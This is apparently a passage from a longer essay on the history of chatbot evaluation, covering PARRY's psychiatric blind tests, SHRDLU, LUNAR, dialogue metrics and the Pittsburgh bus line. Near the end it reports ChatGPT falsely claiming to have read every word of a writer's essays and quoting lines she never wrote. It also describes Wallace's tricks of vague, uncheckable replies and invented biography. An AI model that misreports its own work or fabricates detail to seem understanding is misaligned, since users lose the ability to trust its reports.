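He was one of eight psychiatrists in the experiment that Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971) describe in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes*. Each interviewed PARRY and a paranoid patient from a locked hospital ward near Stanford, and half the sessions began with PARRY. They communicated by teletype, a typewriter connected to a computer. The computer held each message, then printed it at the other end at a regular speed, which hid pauses and typing habits.

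The researchers told the interviewers that they would be questioning hospital patients, and that the teletype was there to remove cues such as tone of voice. They did not mention a simulation, although some interviewers suspected that the computer was doing more than passing on messages. Colby's group had found that judges who know about a program switch from asking about the illness to trying to detect the program.

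This was a sensible precaution in a test of paranoia, but it meant that none of PARRY's questioners had set out to expose it. Their inspection was not quite casual, since they had to make a diagnosis, but they asked PARRY few questions that a doctor would not ask a patient.

PARRY also had human help. Sylvia Weber, a member of the group, checked the psychiatrists' messages to PARRY and retyped any with spelling mistakes, because the program could not handle them. She did not alter PARRY's replies. The human patients received their messages uncorrected. Colby sat with them and typed for those who could not.

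The 1971 report counts four of these patients, one of whom took part four times. *Validation* (1974), Colby's draft of a book chapter, counts three, one of whom took part six times. Only the second count adds up to eight interviews, and if it is right, one patient supplied six of the eight human transcripts.

After each reply, the interviewer rated both the reply and the patient overall for paranoia on a scale from 0 to 9, and explained the ratings aloud to a tape recorder. The recordings show how the persona influenced a trained listener. The psychiatrist who had blamed his own question later asked whether PARRY had been actively trying to avoid the underworld. PARRY replied that no one has any power over gangsters. He recognised this as a non sequitur, but suggested that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. He rated the reply only 2 for paranoia and left the patient's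 overall rating at 9.

Colby's group then mailed transcripts to 105 psychiatrists picked at random from a professional directory. The group did not tell these psychiatrists that a computer was involved either. Each received an interview with PARRY, one with a paranoid patient by the same interviewer, and one with a patient who was not paranoid. Thirty-three returned usable ratings. Nearly all the paranoia ratings for the patient who was not paranoid were zero, so the teletype alone did not make people seem paranoid.

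Colby and colleagues combined the eight interviewers with the 33 readers. Of these 41 judges, 15 rated PARRY more paranoid overall, 20 rated the patient more paranoid, and 6 rated the two equally. The researchers took this rough balance as support for the view that PARRY was a good simulation.

The balance comes from combining the results for the two versions. Of the 17 judges who assessed the strong version, 11 rated it more paranoid than the patient and 2 less. Of the 24 who assessed the weak version, 4 rated it more paranoid and 18 less. The group's second measure ranked the ratings of individual replies, and would average zero if judges treated PARRY and the patient alike. It averaged −0.02, but only because positive scores for the strong version cancelled negative ones for the weak version.

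This result was encouraging for Colby, since psychiatrists had noticed when he turned the paranoia up or down. But most judges thought the strong version was more ill than the patient and the weak version was less ill, so the result is poor evidence that either version was indistinguishable from a patient.

### Patient or program?

In these first tests, nobody had to say which of the two patients was a machine. Colby and Franklin Hilf, a colleague at Stanford, asked that question in a study they published in December 1972. They mailed pairs of transcripts, one with PARRY and one with a patient, to 100 randomly chosen psychiatrists, and this time told them that one interview in each pair was with a computer program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 picked the right transcript and 20 the wrong one.

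Colby and Hilf expected critics to say that psychiatrists know patients but not programs, so they sent the same pairs to 100 randomly chosen members of the Association for Computing Machinery, the professional society for computing. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right and 35 were wrong.

In the first study, 33 psychiatrists rated paranoia without knowing that a program was involved. Computer scientists tried to pick out the program and were right 48 per cent of the time. Retellings of these experiments often confuse the two groups and attribute the 48 per cent score to the 33 psychiatrists.

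A score of 21 out of 41 is about what chance would produce, but it does not prove that the judges could do no better. Colby and Hilf calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result, of about 36 to 66 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of all psychiatrists might therefore have answered correctly. A sample of 41 is too small to detect a modest ability reliably. If 60 per cent of psychiatrists could identify the program, a study of this size would give a statistically significant result less than one time in five.

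More judges would have narrowed this range, but they would all have read the same eight pairs of interviews. With so few patients, the study could show that these transcripts were hard to tell apart, but not that PARRY resembled paranoid patients in general.

The top of the interval is below the 70 per cent in Turing's forecast, so on the numbers alone, PARRY had reached by 1972 the level he expected around 2000. But Turing's interrogators choose their own questions and know that one of the witnesses is a machine. In Colby's experiments, the people who questioned PARRY did not know that a program was involved, and a separate group who did know could not ask questions.

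Colby and Hilf admitted this weakness. They wrote that the judges in an ideal test would be experts in both psychiatry and computing and would conduct the interviews themselves. They said the 1971 program would fail such a test because of "its linguistic and conceptual limitations".

### A PARRY that ignored the interviewer

In the most revealing of the experiments, the researchers made PARRY print its prepared sentences at random, whatever the interviewer said (Colby and Hilf, 1973, *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*). Two psychiatrists interviewed this version. The researchers paired the transcripts with interviews of real patients and sent them to 200 other psychiatrists, asking which was the machine. Of the 69 who replied, 34 were right and 35 were wrong.

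The random program did as well as PARRY. Its judges were also at chance level, although it ignored what they typed. A result at chance therefore cannot show that PARRY followed the conversation or that its rules for fear and anger helped it pass. PARRY's stock of paranoid sentences was enough to produce the same score when the readers expected a disturbed patient.

Colby and Hilf concluded that the question about the machine was too coarse to be useful, and they learned more from detailed ratings. They had mailed pairs of transcripts with the ordinary PARRY to another 400 psychiatrists and asked each to rate four of twelve traits. About 40 judges rated each trait. The judges gave PARRY significantly higher scores than the patients for anger, mistrust and suspiciousness, and a significantly lower score for delusions. Scores for fear and depression did not differ significantly.

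The psychiatrists who received the random version rated some of the same traits, three of which separate the two programs from the patients:

| Average rating, from 0 (none) to 9 | Patients | PARRY | Patients, second group of judges | Random PARRY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to understand language | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Thought disorder | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| Bizarreness | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 4.9 |

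PARRY falls between the patients and the random version on all three measures. It did significantly better than the random version on thought disorder and bizarreness, so its rules did make it seem less disordered. The difference between the two programs in failure to understand language was small enough to be due to chance. A different group of judges rated each program, so comparing the programs with each other is less exact than comparing each program with its patients.

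Psychiatrists could therefore tell, on average, that PARRY understood less than a patient did, but they could not use this to identify the machine. This was probably because they attributed the misunderstandings to illness, as the interviewer did when he decided that the patient was too defensive to answer.

### Illness as an excuse

Shieber uses the term "PARRY's finesse" for choosing a persona or topic that makes a program's failures look natural. He coined it when writing about the winner of the 1991 Loebner contest, a program whose chosen topic was "whimsical conversation", so nonsensical replies fit the topic. He named the technique after PARRY because people had explained the psychiatrists' poor score by noting that paranoid patients often don't respond, or respond with non sequiturs.

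Weizenbaum had made the point earlier in a 1974 parody, announcing his own program for infantile autism. He wrote that it "responds exactly as does an autistic patient — that is, not at all". It could run on a plain typewriter with no computer attached. The parody relies on a crude picture of autism, but it shows that if a program can imitate a condition by failing to respond, a successful imitation is no evidence of what the program can do.

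The philosopher Daniel Dennett also criticised the PARRY tests, and used "parrying" to describe a program giving a random canned response when it has nothing better. His warning about unspoken limits on what judges may ask applies well to the PARRY tests. Nobody had forbidden the eight interviewers to ask PARRY for a sum or a poem, but a psychiatrist who believes he is talking to a frightened patient has no reason to ask for either.

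Shieber notes that the computer scientist Michael Arbib defended PARRY in 1974, and that Weizenbaum published a rejoinder. Colby included the charges of illusion and canned replies in his list of ten criticisms of PARRY. The first was that PARRY is "a conjurer's trick", because people who see it answer a few questions well assume that it could answer many more. Colby conceded that PARRY's knowledge was limited, but said that adding facts alone would not help and could make its performance worse.

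Colby took the second charge more seriously, calling it "a weighty criticism". The charge was that PARRY seemed paranoid only because somebody had written it paranoid lines, so the theory of humiliation was unnecessary. He replied that a program with a list of paranoid sentences still needs rules for choosing between them, and he cited the high rating for thought disorder that the random version had received. He did not mention in that reply that the random version had done just as well as PARRY when judges had to pick out the machine.

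Colby's evidence answers part of the criticism well. The rules made PARRY look less disordered than random selection did, and they let him vary how ill it seemed, neither of which Weizenbaum's silent typewriter could do. The persona also did not excuse every mistake. When Colby's group showed early versions to clinicians, most diagnosed paranoia, but three diagnosed brain damage because PARRY's irrelevant answers made it seem inattentive. The group traced the problem to the way the program processed language. Psychiatrists could therefore find PARRY unconvincing as a paranoid patient, but it is much harder to see what it could have said in those interviews to show them it was a machine.

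In informal experiments, Colby's group found that ordinary judges could not tell a person from a program with limited language skills if the person joked or refused to answer in the expected way. A person who behaves oddly in such a test, as a paranoid patient does, can make a weak program look better.

### A model of paranoia and a test of humanity

In their 1971 report, Colby's group called Turing's game a weak test and preferred to ask experts to judge one trait at a time. Paranoia suited this method because psychiatrists agree about it far more often than about most diagnoses. In one study using teletyped interviews, 94 per cent agreed on which of two patients was more paranoid.

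The researchers who tested PARRY borrowed part of their method from the psychologist Robert Abelson, who had proposed a more elaborate version of Turing's test. In Abelson's version, judges look for a difference between two people, such as their sex or skill, without knowing that a program sometimes replaces one of them. If the judges make mistakes about as often with the program as with the person, the program has successfully imitated that trait. Researchers would repeat the test with other traits. A program could pass on several traits and fail on another, and its author would learn what to fix.

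Colby later distinguished between being paranoid, being a patient and being a person. He thought PARRY did reasonably well at the first two but failed at the third because it had too little knowledge built in. The interviewers in 1971 tested the first two. They asked what had brought the patient to the hospital and what was worrying him, and PARRY had prepared sentences for such questions. In a Turing test, the interrogator tests whether the program can pass as a person, and can ask about anything.

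Colby also thought that Turing's question was too easy to be a good test, because nobody had worked out how human behaviour over a teletype differs from a machine's. As a result, he wrote, "almost anything is accepted as being human". This fits his own transcript studies, in which random sentences had done as well as PARRY. But in the stringent test that he and Hilf had described, expert judges who knew about the program would conduct their own interviews and answer the same question, and the two men expected PARRY to fail.

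A program can also resemble a patient without explaining the illness. Colby's group named three further kinds of evidence that would support PARRY as an explanation of paranoia. Researchers might find in patients a new property first seen in the program. The program might pass new tests of paranoia or share a property newly discovered in patients. A treatment that changed the program might also work on people. In 1971 the group said they were "still some distance away" from all of these. By 1974 Colby could at least predict that, if humiliation drives paranoia, people who learn to tolerate humiliation should become less paranoid.

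Colby built PARRY as a research model, but in 1974 he also proposed that medical students practise on it for hours before they interviewed patients, to learn which remarks made it withhold information or break off the conversation. For this use, Colby and Hilf thought it would be enough to check that the students learned something, whether or not PARRY could pass for human. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Simulated Psychotherapy Client Interactions*, a study of chatbots that play therapy clients, describes PARRY as a research model that was not meant for training therapists, which is true only of its original purpose.

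The only other program in the 1971–73 tests was a random version of PARRY, so none of them compared PARRY with a system built to understand. Wilks and Catizone report that many of PARRY's thousands of users refused to believe it was a computer, but they do not say how many or what these users had expected.

Colby's group kept working on PARRY's grasp of language. In a later study, raters scored the comprehension of the program and of patients from 0 to 9. The new version, PARRY2, received 5.48, a small but statistically significant improvement on its predecessor's 5.25. The patients received 7.42. In 1979 Jon Heiser, Colby and colleagues returned to the blind tests in *Can Psychiatrists Distinguish a Computer Simulation of Paranoia from the Real Thing?*, whose subtitle mentions the limitations of Turing-like tests.

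## Systems built to understand, and how they fared with real users

In August 1970, about a year before psychiatrists first interviewed PARRY, Terry Winograd submitted his doctoral dissertation at MIT on a program called SHRDLU. In the revised version, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971), he complained that ELIZA's answers were often "silly or meaningless" because the program did not understand what people told it. He wanted SHRDLU to understand, so he gave it a subject small enough to describe almost completely. It controlled a simulated robot hand on a display screen, with a table, a box, and some coloured blocks and pyramids. Winograd wanted its grammar to let a stranger type any reasonable sentence within its vocabulary and expect the program to understand it.

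### One command, step by step

In Winograd's sample dialogue, the user first tells SHRDLU to pick up a big red block. A green block is sitting on it, so the program moves the green block to a free space and lifts the red one. The user then tells it to find a block "taller than the one you are holding" and to put "it" in the box.

SHRDLU looks up each word in its dictionary and traces forms such as "holding" back to "hold". Its grammar recognises a command with two parts. As the grammar picks out each phrase, it calls on other parts of the program to check whether the phrase makes sense and fits the scene, rather than leaving these checks until the whole sentence has been parsed.

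SHRDLU's definition of the word "one" includes a small program that looks back through the text for the noun that "one" replaces, which here is "block". SHRDLU then checks its record of the scene to find which block "you are holding" describes, and finds the big red one. Next it looks for something taller and finds a blue block. "It" could still mean either block, so SHRDLU picks the taller one and prints a line telling the user which it chose.

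Next the program has to plan, because its hand is full. SHRDLU puts down the red block, picks up the blue one, places it in the box and prints "OK". When the user asks what the box contains, SHRDLU answers "THE BLUE PYRAMID AND THE BLUE BLOCK". That answer depends on what the program has just done, so nobody could have written it in advance without knowing the user's commands.

SHRDLU can also use the scene to resolve ambiguous grammar. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could mean to put the pyramid that is already on the block into the box, or to put the pyramid onto the block that is already in the box. SHRDLU checks the scene, finds that only the second reading fits, and carries it out without asking.

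SHRDLU also keeps part of the tree of goals behind each action, so the user can ask why it did something. Asked why it picked up a pyramid, it answers that it did so to get rid of the pyramid. When the user keeps asking why, SHRDLU traces the action back to cleaning off a cube, then to building a stack, and finally answers "BECAUSE YOU ASKED ME TO".

SHRDLU had a vocabulary of only about 200 words and took between 5 and 20 seconds to answer a sentence. That vocabulary is several times the "few dozen" words that Wilks and Catizone attribute to programs of this kind, but far smaller than the range of words a visitor might type.

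### The steeple

Late in the dialogue the user begins a question with "does a steeple". SHRDLU interrupts, says that it does not know the word "steeple", and asks the user to clear the line. None of those three words is a keyword in DOCTOR, so ELIZA would answer with a stored remark or "PLEASE GO ON" and would look better in that exchange.

The user then tells SHRDLU that a steeple is a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid. He asks whether there are any steeples, and types "build one". SHRDLU clears a large green cube, puts another on it and adds a pyramid. DOCTOR has no keyword for "build one" either, so the user would get another stock reply.

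If somebody typed "Men are all alike", the opening line of ELIZA's famous conversation, SHRDLU would presumably stop at "men" and apologize for not knowing the word. People who try out a program from curiosity rarely talk only about blocks, so most of what they typed would get the same apology. People call such systems brittle largely because they fail completely and visibly as soon as the input goes beyond what the programmer prepared for.

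Wilks and Catizone also charged that one misplaced word could defeat such a program. Winograd's dialogue gives this little support, since SHRDLU handles a question about "the shortest thing the tallest pyramid's support supports", which many people would need to read twice. But the dialogue was meant to demonstrate the program's features, so it cannot show how often SHRDLU would have failed on sentences from strangers.

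SHRDLU also had a few ready-made replies. Winograd saw no harm in scripting pleasantries, and he used a facility for defining idioms to make the program print "YOU'RE WELCOME!" when the user says "thank you" at the end.

### Guessing what the speaker wants

SHRDLU mostly did what people told it to. Other researchers tried to build programs that could work out what a speaker needed but had not said. Wilks and Catizone give an example from Barbara Grosz's water-pump program. If the user said "Attach the platform to the pump", the program could reply "Where are the bolts?" The user had not mentioned bolts, but the program had a description of the task in which that step required them.

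The Toronto train system had to interpret questions that contained even less information. "The 6.15 to Vancouver?" has no verb and leaves out what the speaker wants to know. But someone who names a train to a railway clerk is probably trying to catch it or meet it, and either way needs to know the platform. "Platform 6" is therefore a helpful answer, even though the speaker didn't ask for the platform.

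People rely on such inferences all the time. In a telephone call that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, a travel agent asks a client which day in May he wants to travel, and he answers that he has a meeting from the 12th to the 15th. The agent has to infer that he mentioned the meeting because he must arrive before it starts. ELIZA could turn this remark into a question about the meeting, but it could not use it to work out a travel date.

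Both systems worked only on tasks whose steps somebody had described beforehand, and Wilks and Catizone say that neither performed very well. Their examples show what kind of inference the programs could make, but to learn how often it succeeded, we need to look at systems that outsiders used.

### Moon rocks

William Woods built LUNAR, one of the first programs designed to understand language. NASA had a database of chemical analyses of the rocks that the Apollo astronauts brought home, and wanted geologists across the country to use it. Woods later told the writer George Johnson that each question needed a Fortran programmer who knew how the tables were laid out. With LUNAR, a geologist could type the question in English.

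In *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering*, Woods (1978) explains how LUNAR worked. A parser analysed the grammar of the question, a set of rules turned the analysis into a short program, and LUNAR ran that program on the database. A geologist could ask for the average concentration of aluminium in high-alkali rocks without knowing that the tables listed aluminium as AL203 and the rocks as TYPEAS. LUNAR had a dictionary of about 3,500 words and a table of 13,000 entries.

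Woods demonstrated an early version of LUNAR in 1971, and geologists at a lunar science conference typed in 111 questions, according to Vice's *How NASA's Forgotten Search Engine for Moon Rocks Boosted AI*. Nobody had told the geologists how to phrase their questions, and the program received them unedited. It answered 78 per cent correctly. Another 12 per cent failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in dictionary entries, and 10 per cent because the program could not analyse or properly interpret the sentence.

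The organisers did not count questions about anything outside the database, or questions that asked for comparisons, which LUNAR could not yet handle. According to Vice, the program had much more trouble with questions from people who were not geologists. The geologists shared a vocabulary and knew what such a table was likely to contain, so their wording was easier to predict. Woods wrote that LUNAR was "never fully put to the test of real operational use".

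Even so, this was a better trial than Wilks and Catizone's account of the 1970s suggests. They do not mention LUNAR, which had a large vocabulary and mostly gave correct answers when people who had not built it asked questions in their own words.

*Out of the Laboratory* describes a later attempt to take such systems further. Weischedel, Walker and colleagues demonstrated IRUS, a large program of this type, in a naval decision-making setting. They also gave a naval research centre the software to build dictionaries for it, so that IRUS's vocabulary no longer depended entirely on its inventors.

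### Flights, and how to mark an answer

In the early 1990s DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a series of tests called ATIS (Air Travel Information System), in which rival teams built programs to answer questions about air travel. The organisers scored each answer against a key that gave the least a correct answer had to contain and the most it could contain. This let them compare programs on the same questions, which nobody had done for PARRY and SHRDLU.

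The main weakness of such keys, as Walker, Litman and colleagues point out in *PARADISE* (1997), is that they allow for only one way of conducting the conversation. A good travel agent may answer a vague request by asking which day the customer wants to fly, but a key that accepts only a list of flights gives no credit for the question. The two traditions were not fully separate here either. Wilks and Catizone list ATIS with PARRY and CONVERSE under pattern matching, as cases where the matching supplied input to some deeper representation.

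Walker and colleagues wanted a score that would work for any style of conversation. They started from an Italian study of two programs that gave out train times. Suppose a caller says he wants to go from Torino to Milano, and the program misrecognizes a city. One program asked directly whether it had the cities right and required a yes or no. The other built its guess into the next question, asking when the caller wanted to leave Merano. The first program completed more transactions, but its conversations were about twice as long. The Italian researchers had no way to decide whether completing transactions or keeping conversations short mattered more.

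PARADISE settles this by asking the users. They carry out set tasks and then rate how satisfied they were. A statistical method called regression finds how strongly the ratings depend on success and on various costs, such as the number of turns or of attempts to repair a misunderstanding. The formula is:

Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here κ (kappa) measures success at the task, each cᵢ is a cost, and Σ means the costs are added together. The weights α and wᵢ come from the regression. N converts each measure to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below its average, so that seconds and misunderstandings can go into one sum.

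Kappa corrects for lucky guesses. If P(A) is the share of details the program got right and P(E) is the share it would get right by chance, then κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)). Suppose a program gets 80 per cent of details right where guessing would get 50 per cent. Its kappa is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6.

Walker and colleagues illustrate the whole formula with invented results for 16 users, eight for each of two train programs:

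| Invented data | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Average kappa | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Average number of repair utterances | 27 | 10.1 |
| Average satisfaction, from 1 to 6 | 2 | 3.5 |

The regression on these figures gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. Program A's kappa, the measure of success, is about 0.24 standard deviations above the average for all 16 users, and its number of repairs is about 0.69 above. Its performance is 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69, or about −0.44. Program B is equally far below the average on both measures, so it scores about 0.44. B scores higher even though it got more details wrong, because its users spent less time correcting it.

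The method allows for the possibility that people prefer a smooth conversation to a successful one, although the numbers are not evidence about real users. If people do have that preference, a program that never stops to admit confusion has an advantage, even among engineers. The formula can't be used to compare DOCTOR or PARRY, because kappa requires a list of details that the user and the program must get across to each other, and a chat with a therapist has no such list.

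Walker and colleagues warned against applying the weights from one task to another. They also noted that kappa is the same whether a system finds a slow train or an express. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review of ways to evaluate such programs, still describes PARADISE as a common baseline, but adds that it is used much less in practice because more sophisticated chatbots are too complex for it.

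DARPA's later Communicator project moved from single questions about flights to planning whole trips by telephone. Researchers who studied the recordings found that callers' frustration was correlated with speech recognition errors, and that the more often the program asked for the same detail, the worse it recognised the answers. Callers also became more frustrated when the program repeated a question word for word than when it rephrased it, whereas ELIZA had varied its wording since 1966 by rotating its templates.

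### The Pittsburgh bus line

The best evidence about real users comes from Let's Go, a telephone service for bus times in Pittsburgh. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it to study how elderly people and non-native speakers talk to computers. In 2004 managers at the city's transport authority rang the experimental system and decided that it could answer calls at night, after their operators had gone home. Until then, night callers had heard a recorded message to ring back in office hours.

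*Let's go public!* (Raux, Langner and colleagues, 2005) describes a program that originally let callers say what they wanted in their own order. This was good for research but fragile, so before opening the line, the team replaced it with a fixed series of questions: an optional route number, then the departure stop, the destination and the time. The program confirmed each answer before going on. The researchers knew this would be slow and would annoy experienced callers, but they thought it gave people the best chance of finding their bus.

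Callers rang from the street, or with the television on and babies crying. In the first three weeks, the program's word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken) was 68 per cent. The same recognition software had an error rate of 17 per cent with native speakers under controlled conditions. Raux and colleagues judged from the recordings that 43.3 per cent of calls succeeded. They also checked a sample of conversations for signs of frustration, such as sighs and swearing, and found at least one in 31 per cent of them.

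*Doing Research on a Deployed Spoken Dialogue System* (Raux, Bohus and colleagues, 2006) describes what went wrong over a year and some 20,000 calls. The success rate fell almost linearly as the word error rate rose. The program also misjudged when to speak. In 85 per cent of the 102 calls examined for this problem, it made mistakes such as interrupting itself because of a noise or missing its turn.

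They also tested how much freedom to give callers. About 1,000 calls began with "What can I do for you?" and about 1,000 with a request for a bus number or departure place. The program failed to understand the first answer in 52.9 per cent of the open calls and 32.2 per cent of the restricted ones. When it failed to understand, it gave examples of what to say, and after a second failure it asked the restricted question. By the end of the call, the difference had almost gone. The program collected enough information to respond in 51.5 per cent of the open calls and 54.9 per cent of the restricted ones, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

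### In the laboratory and on the street

Most trials of spoken systems have used people who were easier to recruit than bus passengers. Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007), in *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, looked at 15 such studies and found that most had recruited students or colleagues, put them in a quiet room and given them fixed tasks. The TRAINS-95 trial, which used sixteen students, was of this kind.

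To compare recruited users with real ones, Ai and colleagues had 39 students and others from the University of Pittsburgh call Let's Go from a laboratory, and compared 102 of their conversations with 200 ordinary calls to the same version. The program completed 80.7 per cent of the laboratory conversations and 67 per cent of the real ones. The recruits did better even though one of their three tasks required a change of bus, which the program could not handle. They also talked more and persisted for longer, while real callers interrupted and asked for help more often.

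Completion overstates success, since a call counted as complete once the program had gathered enough to give some answer. In 2006 Raux and colleagues found that 79 per cent of completed calls gave callers what they needed. If that was still true a year later, about 53 per cent of the real calls succeeded.

A stricter comparison followed in 2010, when four teams built programs for the same bus line. Black, Burger and colleagues report in *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* that speech researchers first tested the programs on set tasks, and the three most stable then took calls from the public. A call counted as successful only if the caller received a correct result.

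| Program | Success in the controlled test | Success with real callers | Word error rate, controlled | Word error rate, real callers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 64.9% | 60.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| System 3 | 89.4% | 64.6% | 27.9% | 42.5% |
| System 4 | 74.6% | 71.9% | 27.5% | 35.7% |

System 3 was easily the best in the controlled test, but lost about 25 percentage points with the public. The drops for the other two were small enough to be due to chance, since each program took fewer than 100 calls in the controlled test. System 4 did best with real callers and gave them the least freedom, always asking for one detail at a time. Black and colleagues think this probably made the public's answers easier to recognise, whereas the speech researchers may have spoken in much the same way whatever the program asked.

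One of the more sophisticated methods also disappointed in public use. A program could track many possible versions of what a caller had said, each with a probability, instead of settling on its best guess. In laboratory studies, this had made programs more resistant to recognition errors. Williams was surprised to find, in *An Empirical Evaluation of a Statistical Dialog System in Public Use*, that with real callers the method improved accuracy for only two of the four details the program needed and reduced accuracy for the other two.

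### The charge against theory

Wilks and Catizone wrote that nearly thirty years of theory had "not led to much robust conversational performance". The bus line partly supports their claim. Its builders gave up open conversation before they opened the line to the public, and five years later the most rigid program did best with the public, although another had done better in the laboratory.

But Let's Go had to recognize speech, a difficulty PARRY never faced. PARRY's users typed, and in the psychiatrists' interviews an assistant even corrected their spelling. Wilks and Catizone note that speech research had developed separately and that the programs they discuss all used typed text. Much of the trouble in Pittsburgh arose before the program had any words to interpret. A scripted chatbot on the same line could have kept talking despite the noise, but that would not have helped the caller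 find a bus.

A scriptwriter could not have solved the problem by adding more replies either. The database listed 14,983 stops, which allows about 224 million journeys between pairs of stops, even before counting departure times, and the timetable changed about every three months. A program has to record where the caller is, where he wants to go and when, and then look up the answer. A program that does this is already a simple understanding system, however rigid its questions. With a success rate of 43 per cent, Let's Go was a poor substitute for a human operator, but callers at that hour had previously reached a recording.

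Wilks and Catizone also planned to use more theory. They describe conversational skill as a compromise between having something to say and listening, and concede that listening is much harder "because it requires understanding". To improve CONVERSE's listening, they wanted to add ViewGen, a method for modelling what the other person believes and wants. In their survey of the field, they group such work with James Allen's.

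## Why a canned reply can pass for understanding

Many users of ELIZA and PARRY did not quickly notice that the programs barely listened, which is surprising if listening is the hard part of conversation. Programmers and philosophers have offered several explanations. These can all be true at once, but they imply different outcomes when a conversation runs long or a user stops being polite.

### What the reader adds

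The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people normally assume the other person in a conversation is cooperating. Suppose a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The driver concludes that the garage sells petrol and is probably open. The passer-by said neither, but the reply would be no help unless both were true.

A user who assumes that DOCTOR's replies have a point will look for one and usually find it. Shieber compares this with the appeal of newspaper horoscopes and roadside psychics. People also see ships in clouds. Shieber does not think this tendency is a flaw, because we need to notice subtle patterns to learn and communicate.

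Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that even very brief use of ELIZA could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The sociologist Sherry Turkle later popularised the name "ELIZA effect" for this. In 1995 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used the term for people's readiness to credit a computer with far more understanding than its words justify. His simplest example is a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU", which a naive customer might take for gratitude although it is only stored text.

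The customer is right that the words express thanks. Many philosophers who follow Grice would disagree, because they hold that language has meaning only if somebody intends to communicate something by it. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that a chatbot's sentences keep their ordinary meaning even if the program has no intentions or mind. On their view, a user who reads "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED" as an expression of sympathy has understood the sentence correctly, but would be wrong to infer that the program feels sorry.

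The best-known story about people thinking ELIZA understood them is weak evidence that they thought so. Block reports in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private. Wallace writes in *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E.* that a secretary was outraged to learn that Weizenbaum could read the conversations. Both versions show a wish for privacy, but people also want privacy when they write a diary, so neither shows that she thought the program understood her. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam later objected that her father had told the story as proof of stupidity and missed the woman's need to express her feelings.

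Turkle also found that many users avoided questions they knew ELIZA would handle badly. They were keeping up an illusion they enjoyed, much as a theatre audience does, and may have had no false beliefs about the program.

If readers supply much of the meaning, even random sentences should sometimes pass for conversation, and in Colby and Hilf's experiment they did. But readers could just as readily find meaning in the replies of a system built to understand, so this tendency alone cannot explain why scripted chatbots impressed people more. SHRDLU's failures, however, left readers little to interpret. It stopped at "steeple", for example, and said that it did not know the word.

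### Replies that nobody can check

Richard Wallace, who wrote the chatbot ALICE, had no interest in sport as a boy, so he learned to answer "Did you see the game last night?" with "No, who won?" If somebody asked which team he wanted to win the Super Bowl, he said the one that scored the most points. Wallace presents these tricks as a model for chatbot replies. Such answers sound relevant and contain nothing that could turn out to be false.

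A system built to understand has to risk more errors than a scripted one. LUNAR answered 78 per cent of the geologists' questions correctly, so a geologist who typed ten questions could expect about two failures. DOCTOR could have answered all ten with "WHY DO YOU ASK" and its other stock replies, giving no correct answers but saying nothing false. A visitor who only wants to chat may notice errors more readily than missing information, and will then prefer DOCTOR, unlike a geologist who needs the aluminium content of a rock.

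PARRY did make definite statements about bookmakers and a racetrack, but these concerned its own invented past, and an interviewer at a teletype could not check whether the patient had ever been to Bay Meadows. Wallace used the same method for questions about a particular player, answering them with made-up biography such as "I heard his brother was a boxer".

By this account, a program should be easiest to catch when it says something specific about a subject the user knows well. Stone and Stojnić describe a 2025 case in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays for a literary agent. ChatGPT praised one for its "unflinching emotional clarity" without having retrieved the text. That praise would suit many essays. When she asked whether it was really reading her work, ChatGPT replied that it had read every word and quoted a phrase about Instagram. Guinzburg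 answered that the lines it quoted were not hers.

A vague reply can pass for understanding only as long as the user does not expect anything specific. This is also true of ChatGPT, although it is not a scripted chatbot. One user became suspicious of its comments because they left out details that a real reader would have mentioned.

### Who asks the questions

Wilks and Catizone built CONVERSE on a hunch they took from PARRY, that a program seems human if it has "something to say". People talk because they want to affect the world, and a program that appears to want something will resemble them. If the program is interesting or demanding enough for the user to play along, the user also has less opportunity to ask questions that would expose it.

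CONVERSE therefore tried to end its remarks with a question whenever it could. Wilks and Catizone print about ten minutes of its conversation with a judge in the 1997 Loebner contest. The program asked seven questions, starting with the judge's name and ending with what would happen to Bill Clinton. The judge answered at some length and asked none himself. Wilks and Catizone chose this extract, so it shows the method at its best, and the conversation with the judge who wanted to discuss sculpture went very differently.

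They knew the method had a limit, because a program that never departs from its script also reveals that it is a program. Their other example is Racter, which they call PARRY's only real rival in thirty years as an interesting program. They write that it was so zany that many people did not want to interrupt it with topics of their own, though "others were less charmed".

Racter became widely known in 1984 through a book of stories and verse, *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*. Wallace quotes a passage about two lovers that ends "They have love but they also have typewriters. That is interesting." He calls the book a hoax because, at the very least, an editor picked the sensible passages out of many random ones. The book is therefore poor evidence of what Racter was like in conversation, where nobody removes the dull lines. Shieber adds that free verse written by a computer is unfalsifiable,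 like whimsical conversation, because no line can count as a mistake.

Wallace once tested opening lines by having an early version of ALICE start each conversation with one chosen at random from about 40, and he recorded how long people stayed. "What is your favorite movie?" led to the longest conversations on average, and "What do you think caused World War I?" led to the shortest. He has since lost the data, so this is only weak evidence. But almost anyone can answer a question about films, and a scriptwriter can prepare for many of the likely answers.

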